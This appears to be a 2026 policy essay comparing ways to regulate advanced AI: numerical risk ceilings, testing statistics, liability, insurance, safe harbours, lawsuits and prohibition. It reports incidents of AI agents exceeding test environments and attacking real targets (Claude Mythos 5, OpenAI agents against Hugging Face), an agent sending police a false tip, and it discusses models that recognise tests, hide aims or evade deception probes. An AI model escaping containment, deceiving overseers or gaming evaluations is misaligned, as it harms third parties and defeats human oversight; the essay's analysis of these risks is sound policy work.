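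Russell's nuclear figure is also much stricter than the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Engineers can't run a reactor for 10,000 years to check, so they list the ways the core could lose its cooling, estimate how often each one begins, and multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose the power grid fails once in ten years, the back-up generators fail to start one time in a thousand, and operators then fail to restore power in time one time in ten. This sequence of failures would damage the core about once in 100,000 years. Engineers add up the frequencies of all such sequences to get a total. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a version of this method, the fault tree, for AI systems. The method can support a far lower limit than tests of the whole plant could, because engineers can test a generator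 thousands of times.

In May 2025 Tegmark told the Guardian that AI companies should do a similar calculation, working out the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system before building one. He calls this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the first nuclear test once the odds of a runaway reaction were calculated to be slightly less than one in three million. The physicists could work from equations for nuclear reactions, but AI companies have no comparable theory of how their systems behave, so most of their evidence has to come from tests.

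### How far testing can bound a risk

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A limit of one in a million therefore requires about three million clean trials, which is where the self-driving car's three million miles came from. If one trial fails, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the developer needs about 4.7 million trials with no second failure. These figures assume 95% confidence, at which a system exactly at the limit would still pass one time in twenty. If a legislature required 99%, the developer would need about 4.6 million clean trials.

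A ceiling on harm per year is much harder to meet, because a popular system gets so much use. If people use a system U times a year and the law allows L harmful events a year, the limit for each use is L/U. The developer then needs 3U/L clean trials, equal to 3/L years of ordinary use. That is 300 years' worth of use for a ceiling of one event per century, and 300 million years' worth for Russell's ceiling of one in 100 million a year. Because testers can't count extinctions, they would also have to count lesser events, such as attempts to escape from a test environment, and then argue about how often one of those would lead to disaster.

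Some failures are common enough for a small test to find. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In nine of the runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If all 43 runs had been clean, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 7%. The result also doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models were off.

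The formula holds only if the trials come from the conditions in which people will use the system, and an adversary does not choose inputs at random. Suppose one prompt in a trillion makes a model explain how to build a weapon. Three million random prompts would almost certainly miss it, and the measured failure rate would be zero. An attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time and post it online for others. Adversarial testing helps, but its result depends on how good the testers are compared with later attackers. Conditions also change after release. Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume they will, partly because powerful AI itself creates new situations.

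The calculation also fails if the system can recognise tests. A model that behaves well only in tests produces the same clean record as a harmless one, so someone who gave odds of 19 to 1 that a model was harmless should give the same odds after three million clean trials. Anthropic and AISI have already disagreed about whether better training or awareness of being tested explained why newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in AISI's scenario, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

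### Aguirre's third tier

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, makes a limit on risk part of a full regulatory scheme. He argues that governments should prevent the development of AGI for now and encourage controllable AI tools instead. For the most capable systems that remain legal, he wants extensive guarantees that they are safe and controllable before they are developed and deployed.

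The tiers in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* sort systems the same way as the Institute's standards. They differ mainly at the third tier, which covers systems strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers of these systems need a safety case that "guarantees" the risk of major harm is below an authorised level and shows that the system meets a list of specifications.

Aguirre's list includes the four properties that the Institute wants formally verified at this tier, such as a kill-switch, and adds alignment with human values. A safety case can include even incomplete evidence about a model's values, but formal verification can't start until somebody has defined those values mathematically.

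Suppose a developer has a proof that its kill-switch works, extensive test results, and a partial account of how the model reaches its decisions. The system would fail the Institute's standards, because three of the four required proofs are missing. Under Aguirre's scheme, national authorities would decide whether the evidence as a whole puts the risk below the authorised level. This gives them much more discretion, and they could be persuaded by a mistaken argument. But Aguirre's rule is stricter in one respect, because its limit on total harm would have to cover honest mistakes. A system that controls a power grid might satisfy all four of the Institute's proofs and still cause a disaster through such a mistake.

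Aguirre seems to use "guarantee" to mean something looser than a formal proof, since his liability rules accept either a proof of safety or a risk analysis showing negligible expected harm. His tiers leave governments to set the authorised level of risk. If authorities accepted only a formal proof as a guarantee, the two schemes would be nearly the same.

### What developers can show in 2026

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to the evidence such a law would require, and they state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divided the question into separate claims, including that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very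 unlikely", that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists, and that the models are "unlikely" to be concealing strong abilities.

Suppose, for illustration, that these phrases mean a 2% chance of misalignment, a 40% chance that the safeguards fail and a 10% chance of concealed abilities. Their product is 0.08%, which is 80,000 times Russell's limit of one in 100 million. Even that figure assumes that the three are independent, but a model that hid its aims would probably hide its abilities as well.

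In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a deeper investigation might have found more or less reassuring evidence.

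METR's reason matters for a law, because a limit on risk that depends on a model's weakness lasts only until developers build a stronger model. Anthropic's models may already be close to that point in automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February edition and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low".

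In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that deep access had let its spring assessment state a limit on risk with fewer caveats. But outsiders may still be unable to check the result. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A statute could give official assessors the right to see such evidence, which would help the regulator more than the public.

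More access to test results would not solve the problem of a model that hides its aims. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept that tests can give good evidence that a model has some ability and can bound bias or lack of robustness, but they deny that tests can show the absence of hidden objectives or deception. They find comparisons with aviation and medical devices unpersuasive because engineers understand how those products fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions the products face.

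Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model. One source is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. In an experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one answer in ten were deceptive, between 0.1% and 0.6% of the answers the probe didn't flag would be deceptive. That is real progress, and no number of clean tests could provide it if the model recognised the tests, but the rate is still far above one in a million. They acknowledge that a developer could also train a model to satisfy the probe, so they want two further checks. One alters the model's internal activity to find which parts cause a behaviour, and the other compares the model before and after safety training. They think outside assessors could now run the simpler checks securely on models of up to about 70 billion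 parameters, but not the full set on the largest models.

### The objection of false precision

Critics can fairly say that a risk estimate without a sound model behind it only looks scientific. Experts disagree widely about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A company required to estimate the risk could choose assumptions that put its estimate just under the permitted limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk even over a period of months, because nobody knows whether AI that improves itself will suddenly become far more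 capable. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

Nuclear power is the usual model for such limits, but core meltdowns have been more frequent than the American benchmark of one in 10,000 reactor-years. Commercial reactors have had five major meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one in 4,000: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. At Fukushima a single tsunami disabled back-up generators at several reactors, so multiplying the generators' separate failure rates would have greatly underestimated the risk.

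Defenders of numerical limits can use the same accident. If an engineer states the expected frequency of large tsunamis as a number instead of calling it "very low," a geologist has something specific to dispute before one arrives. Cotra similarly complains that AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She proposes producing and publishing much more evidence before auditing any claims, and a requirement to state assumptions as numbers would fit well with that. A developer also does not have to rely on a single model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a set of them, and a cautious regulator could insist that the risk stay below the ceiling under every one.

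This reply justifies asking for the calculation, but it doesn't make a very small answer believable. If M is the event that the developer's model is right, then

P(harm) = P(harm | M) × P(M) + P(harm | not M) × P(not M).

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and, if so, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. Model error then adds a risk of one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the first risk and a thousand times Russell's limit. A formal proof can reduce the first risk to zero, but it leaves the risk from model error unchanged.

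Lawmakers would therefore have to say whether the ceiling covers the possibility that the model is wrong. If it does, no developer could honestly claim to meet Russell's figure with the evidence available in 2026. A ceiling of one in a thousand would be closer to what assessors might be able to judge, but the law would then openly permit that chance of catastrophe.

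## The case for liability, safe harbours and insurance instead of a mandate

A government could let developers choose their own safety measures and make them pay for any harm their systems cause. A developer might then commission a formal proof, keep its system off the internet, or decide that the system isn't worth building. Supporters of this approach argue that a developer usually knows better than a regulator how its system might fail and what each precaution costs. If isolating a system prevents the same accidents as a proof at a fifth of the price, a developer facing full liability will isolate it, while a proof requirement would make the developer pay for the proof anyway.

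Liability doesn't require anyone to define harm formally in advance either, because a court considers harm that has already happened. It also lets victims sue over accidents that happen before a model is released. A rule about deployment would not have applied to the July 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works better than regulation when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, but worse when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause or might never be sued. All of these conditions could hold for advanced AI at once, so the case for liability depends on making sure that developers can pay and that victims can find them.

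### What a developer stands to lose

Suppose that verifying a system costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $1 trillion. Without liability, verification is worth 1% of $10 billion to the developer, or $0.1 billion, so the developer doesn't verify. Society would gain 1% of $1,010 billion, or $10.1 billion, about ten times the cost of verification. Economists call the trillion dollars an externality, because it falls on people who had no part in the decision.

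Full liability closes this gap. If the developer has to compensate everyone, verification is worth $10.1 billion to the developer too, so it spends the $1 billion.

But if the developer can lose only $50 billion in all before it goes bankrupt, verification is worth just $0.5 billion to it, and it declines again. This is the judgment-proof problem: the threat of damages has little effect on a company that could never pay them. In general, a developer that cares only about money verifies if

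Δp × min(A, D + H) > c,

where Δp is the cut in the chance of disaster, A the most the developer can lose, D its own loss, H the harm to others and c the cost of verification. In this example, A has to be more than $100 billion. Once the total damage exceeds A, the size of H no longer matters. The developer has no more reason to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster than a $50 billion one.

Google's parent company could lose far more than $100 billion, so the largest developers would pay for verification at this price, but they would still spend too little on more expensive measures. A company that could lose $300 billion would pay up to $3 billion to reduce the risk by one percentage point, although society would gain from spending up to $10.1 billion. If AI caused human extinction, no company could cover the damages and nobody would be alive to sue.

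### Strict liability and damages for near misses

In an American negligence case, the victim has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. That could be very hard with a neural network, because the victim might have to show which change to its training would have prevented the accident. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove a lack of care. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, compares it to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner pays for anyone it hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. The idea gained support in October after several incidents with AI agents, including one in which an Anthropic agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

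Kahn also warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that releases an open-source model can't control what others do with it but might have to pay for any harm that results. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes might also prefer to provide those customers' services itself.

From 9 December 2026, European Union member states must apply a revised Product Liability Directive, a version of strict liability that treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. A court can presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. If the EU required proof of safety before deployment, a victim might therefore be able to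 use a missing proof as evidence of a defect.

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill, reported on 1 October, that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents under civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's support for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*). A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released her CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described a House Democrat's proposal of the same date as draft legislation.

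Strict liability doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, because a developer may still lack the money to pay for the harm it causes. To address this, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages after near misses, meaning small accidents that could have been catastrophic. Punitive damages go beyond the victim's loss, and courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would drop that condition so that a developer pays for the risk it took as well as the harm it caused.

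For example, if a certain kind of carelessness leads to 100 near misses for every disaster, a court could charge the developer one hundredth of the trillion-dollar harm, or $10 billion, for each near miss. A company with $50 billion could pay that. Verification that cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point would prevent one near miss on average and save the developer $10 billion, so the developer would be willing to pay $1 billion for it.

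This is the most direct answer to the judgment-proof problem, but a court would need to know the ratio of near misses to disasters. If there were 100 near misses for every disaster and the court assumed 10,000, the developer would pay only $100 million for each near miss and wouldn't verify. Courts would therefore need much the same estimate of catastrophic risk as regulators enforcing a risk ceiling.

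American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, a $10 billion award would be a thousand times the compensation.

Large penalties would also give developers a reason to hide near misses. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Weil's proposal would work only alongside strict incident-reporting rules and protection for employees who report incidents.

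### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, as many countries require of drivers. If the developer with $50 billion had to buy cover for a further $60 billion of harm, verification would reduce the insurer's expected losses by $0.6 billion, which the insurer could pass on as a lower premium. Verification would also reduce the developer's own expected losses by $0.5 billion. The total benefit of $1.1 billion would be just enough to justify the cost, even though the insurance would cover only part of the trillion dollars of harm.

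Insurance encourages developers to verify their systems only if insurers can tell which developers are safer. If an insurer charges every developer the same, none of them saves anything by verifying. Motor insurers can set prices using records of millions of accidents, but there has never been an AI catastrophe to base prices on. An insurer might demand proofs, tests or access to a developer's records before offering cover, and would then act as a private regulator with its own money at stake.

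So far, insurers have mostly limited their exposure. Since January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London have sold specialist cover since 2025 for losses caused by an AI system performing worse than expected, for example when a chatbot gives customers wrong answers. That cover is useful to ordinary businesses but has little to do with catastrophes.

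Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share offering that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Accounts of the warning differ. Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, writes that there may be no single insurer with the capacity, while lawyers for a group of nonprofits, citing an amended filing of 10 November, say that even the whole industry combined may not have it. Anthropic's insurance did not pay the full amount of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much smaller loss than a catastrophe would cause.

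The broader warning is plausible. The world's reinsurers, which insure insurers, held roughly $700 billion of capital in 2025, and they also need it to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

Congress has already set up a liability scheme for nuclear power, where the worst case is uninsurable. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of cover for its site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Because each operator pays for the others' accidents, they have a reason to watch one another's safety. But the Act caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what happens beyond it. A similar pool for AI would strengthen incentives to prevent moderate accidents, but the public would still bear most of a trillion-dollar loss. American nuclear operators also need a licence, so the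 country has never relied on insurance alone to keep reactors safe.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour reduces a developer's liability if the developer meets a safety standard. Verification remains voluntary, but a developer that refuses it faces stricter legal rules.

Aguirre's version starts with strict liability for AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any company that contributed to the harm. This helps when a small company runs a large company's model and can't pay for the damage. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

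A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system is guaranteed to be safe, secure and controllable. Other safe harbours would cover systems that are weak, narrow or passive, and those trained and run with at most a tenth of the computing power at which the proposed ban begins. An agency, or an auditor it has accredited, would have to approve the developer's safety case for most of these safe harbours, but credible estimates would be enough to show that a system is within the limit on computing power.

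Under Aguirre's rules, a developer with a proof still has to pay if its carelessness causes harm, for example if it left ice out of the world model after drivers had reported icy roads. The developer therefore still has an incentive to look for mistakes in the model. Aguirre wants these rules to operate alongside his risk tiers, so for the most capable systems they would add to a mandate rather than replace it.

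In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a safe harbour as an alternative to both regulation and lawsuits. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Any developer could choose to join. Certified developers would be immune from tort claims (private suits for injury or loss) over other people's misuse of their models. They would lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

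Ball would license several of these bodies so that they compete on cost and method. Competition could reward the most lenient certifier, especially if developers pay for their own certification. To guard against this, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of a certifier that ignores violations, and every developer certified by that body would lose protection. This gives careful developers a reason to avoid a lax certifier.

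Ball's case against ordinary liability is strongest for misuse by customers. Telephone companies don't pay for frauds that people commit by phone, and he thinks AI will be just as basic to the economy. He imagines someone selling spring water that gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything the drinkers ever do. He expects victims to sue whichever company has the most money, however little it contributed to the harm. Lawsuits are also expensive. Roughly half of what defendants pay in American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% under the federal vaccine injury programme.

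The comparison with telephones is limited because an AI model, unlike a telephone company, can help someone plan a fraud, and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball also notes that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. This supports giving developers immunity only if they meet demanding standards.

A safe harbour can persuade even a judgment-proof developer to verify. Suppose the developer that can lose $50 billion faces a 4% chance of a disaster through misuse without verification and a 3% chance with it. If it refuses certification, its expected loss is 4% of $50 billion, or $2 billion. If it verifies and gains immunity, it risks only its own $10 billion, for an expected loss of $0.3 billion. The saving of $1.7 billion is well above the $1 billion cost of verification. But the developer has little reason to go further, because cutting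 the risk by another percentage point would save it only $0.1 billion. In practice, developers would do no more than the certifier's standard requires, so that standard would matter almost as much as the standard in a mandate.

In 2025, California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a bill along these lines, SB 813. Under the bill, state-approved private bodies, now usually called independent verification organisations, would have certified AI models. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage. The bill did not become law that year, and SB 53, which did, contains no such safe harbour.

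Anthropic has since proposed outside evaluation without legal protection in return, in a draft federal bill that leaked in October. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a response from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft preserves state common law on liability and that its risk threshold does not absolve companies. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards, relying on an independent evaluator's assessment. Mowshowitz objects that this evaluator, chosen by the developer, would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

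### Harm that nobody can trace

Every version of liability needs a defendant, and Omohundro argues that advanced AI will often leave victims without one. People have downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than a billion times, and anyone with a consumer graphics card can modify a copy. An attacker could use a modified copy anonymously or make the attack appear to come from somebody else, and a sufficiently capable AI system could erase the records of its actions.

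One reply is to raise the damages when victims can identify the developer responsible. If they can trace only one harm in five, courts could multiply each award by five, so that the developer's expected damages equal the harm it causes. This works for moderate harms, but multiplying a trillion-dollar award makes no difference to a company that can pay only $50 billion.

Courts can also divide damages among several companies that may have caused an injury. In 1980 the California Supreme Court heard a case brought by women who had been injured by a drug their mothers took. Many companies had sold the drug in the same form, and the women could not tell which one had made their mothers' pills, so the court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers according to market share. This approach may be harder to apply to AI, because the pills were interchangeable, while a model modified by a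 hacker may behave very differently from the one its developer released.

Omohundro suggests a partial remedy himself. Cloud companies could keep signed records of the models that run on their machines and the content those models produce. Social media sites could refuse content without such a record, and drone makers could block AI systems of unknown origin from controlling their drones. He accepts that courts could then assign liability within the part of the internet that uses these records, though he still prefers provable contracts.

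His objection is strongest for open models and criminal users. But in 2026 investigators traced several serious incidents to the companies running the agents, though sometimes slowly. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim days later, and Anthropic seems to have found its agent's false police tip only when it searched old logs. Liability can therefore influence the companies that build the most capable systems, even if it rarely reaches someone running a stolen or modified copy.

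### The lawsuits of November 2026

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the state says involved about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack.

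Ball's safe harbour would not have protected OpenAI from private claims over this attack, because no customer misused the model. In 2025 he had written that a company probably should be liable if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. The attack also resembles the near misses Weil had in mind. Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which is little harm compared with what 700 capable hackers might have done.

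California is not seeking punitive damages for that larger risk. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. It wants OpenAI to repay improperly obtained money, surrender any profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants.

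The penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 incidents counted once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which would not deter a company of OpenAI's size. But California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public, and in a 1973 case over encyclopaedia sales the state's Supreme Court counted one violation for each customer the sellers had deceived. A million deceived customers would bring the total to $5 billion.

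A court order could matter more than the money. California wants the judge to make OpenAI stop the alleged unlawful practices and abate the nuisance. A judge could order the company to cut its test environments off from the internet and monitor them constantly, without deciding what a safe AI model is. That would be a useful remedy for the failures the state alleges, but it would come after the accident and bind only one company.

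Four days earlier, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, had asked the same court for something much broader, an order stopping Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They argue in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems, and cite the companies' own warnings of catastrophe as evidence.

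Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it accepted that staff time spent responding to a threat to an organisation's mission could count. Even if the nonprofits can show such a loss, the judge would have to decide what evidence would justify lifting a freeze. The judge would then be setting a safety standard for the whole industry without a regulator's expertise or guidance from the legislature. Aguirre's proposal addresses part of this difficulty by calling for legislation that specifies when courts may halt the development of a high-risk system.

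Congress could also change the law while the cases are pending. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Both lawsuits rely on general state law rather than rules written for AI, so whether they survive might depend on how broadly Congress words the override.

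## The case against any proof requirement: resilience or outright prohibition

Critics of a proof requirement disagree about whether it would restrict AI too much or too little. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would let development continue while strengthening society's defences against misuse and accidents. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all intellectual work. A rule about deployment does not satisfy people who fear superintelligence, because a company could build such a system before proving anything about its safety.

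### Safety depends on how people use a model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This slow pace would give people time to find and fix problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety depends more on the context of use than on the model. Suppose someone asks a model for an email telling staff to log in to a new payroll site. A payroll department might send that email, and so might a fraudster with a fake site. The text is identical, so no rule about the text alone can allow the honest email and block the fraud. They would put the main defences where more information is available. An email provider can see that one sender has written to 10,000 strangers, a browser can warn about a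 suspicious site, and a second login step can make a stolen password useless.

If they are right, a proof about the model's outputs would have to permit or forbid the email for everyone. Dalrymple and colleagues would put the missing information in the world model, but for a general-purpose system that means describing everyone who might use it and what they want.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to limiting who can have powerful models. Such limits get harder to enforce as powerful models become cheaper, and a society that relies on them may neglect the defences it will need when a model leaks. They prefer measures that help whether or not the worst fears about AI are justified, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better cyber defences. For example, attackers can use automated tools to find flaws in software, but its makers can run the same tools before release. Vitalik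 Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued similarly in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for speeding up defensive technologies such as vaccines and air filtration.

Advocates of proof can reply that some systems cause harm without a malicious user. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, and because this happened during a test, slow adoption gave no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the test environment was part of the context, and that better isolation would have contained the agents. That answer resembles Omohundro's proposal, in which provable contracts also control what a system can reach. They would still disagree with him about whether the law should require such controls, backed by proofs, everywhere.

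The pace of AI research is also a problem for their timetable. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were getting better at clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in the research itself. Hospitals and banks may still adopt AI slowly, but a system inside a laboratory could be dangerous before they adopt it.

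Resilience works best for harms that people can survive and repair. A bank can refund a fraud victim, whereas an engineered virus might kill millions before anyone has a vaccine. Buterin partly accepts this. He wrote in 2025 that if liability rules proved too weak, he would favour having a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

### The cost of delay

While a developer works on a proof, people go without whatever the system would have done for them. Drug regulation, which Tegmark and Omohundro rely on as a comparison, has had this drawback too. In 1962 Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year had fallen by more than half. Later economists found that British drug research had also become much less productive, so the law probably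 explains only part of the fall. But the FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide in the early 1960s spared the United States most of the birth defects that the drug caused in more than 10,000 children elsewhere.

If we count only lives, a delay is worthwhile when

Δp × L > B × T,

where Δp is the cut in the chance of disaster, L the number of people the disaster would kill, B the number of lives the system would save each year, and T the delay in years. Suppose a medical AI system would save 100,000 lives a year and a proof takes two years, so that waiting costs 200,000 lives. If the worst possible accident would kill 1,000 people, the delay isn't worthwhile even if the accident was otherwise certain. If the system could kill all eight billion people, the delay is worthwhile as long as it cuts that chance by more than one in 40,000.

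The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers much larger benefits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since it might cure disease and ageing. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who accepts Sundar Pichai's 10% estimate of catastrophe, and takes it to mean extinction, should therefore wait if a year's work would remove a tenth of the risk, or one percentage point. If the total risk were 0.5%, even eliminating it would not justify a year's delay. This calculation ignores future generations. Counting people who would never be born makes extinction far worse and strengthens the case for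 waiting.

Advocates reply that they would delay only the most dangerous systems. The Future of Life Institute's standards would not require a proof for AlphaFold, so much of the medical benefit could still arrive. This is a good answer if narrow tools can do most of what people want from AI. It is weaker if the largest benefits need general and autonomous systems, or if developers can't produce the required proofs, in which case T has no limit.

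### A veto over computing

The writer Cory Doctorow gave the classic warning about such controls in a 2011 talk, *The Coming War on General Computation*. He argued that engineers know how to build a computer that runs any program, but not one that runs every program except those that somebody finds objectionable. The closest they can get, he said, is a computer that monitors its owner and blocks some instructions. Doctorow was mainly discussing copyright, but Tegmark and Omohundro's chips would also block instructions from their owners, and the body that set the rules would decide what people could run.

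*'Safe and Effective'*, an article in the newsletter Dossier, makes the political version of this argument against a March 2026 bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. It warns that every model and feature would need federal approval, and that approval would depend on the politics of whoever was in office. It also complains that the bill doesn't define "safe and effective" or limit what counts as a threat to "the future of humanity".

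A proof requirement could give officials less discretion than that. If the specification is public and anyone can run the checker, an official can't reject a valid proof just because the model gives unwelcome political answers. American developers had no such protection in June 2026, when the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models out of public use without a published safety standard. But the checker only guards against bias in applying the rule, so a government could still write its political preferences into the specification.

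### The Statement on Superintelligence

People who want a prohibition object to a licensing system because it lets companies keep working towards superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon.

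*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the data-centre bill, quotes the Statement's two conditions for lifting the prohibition. There must be a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support the project.

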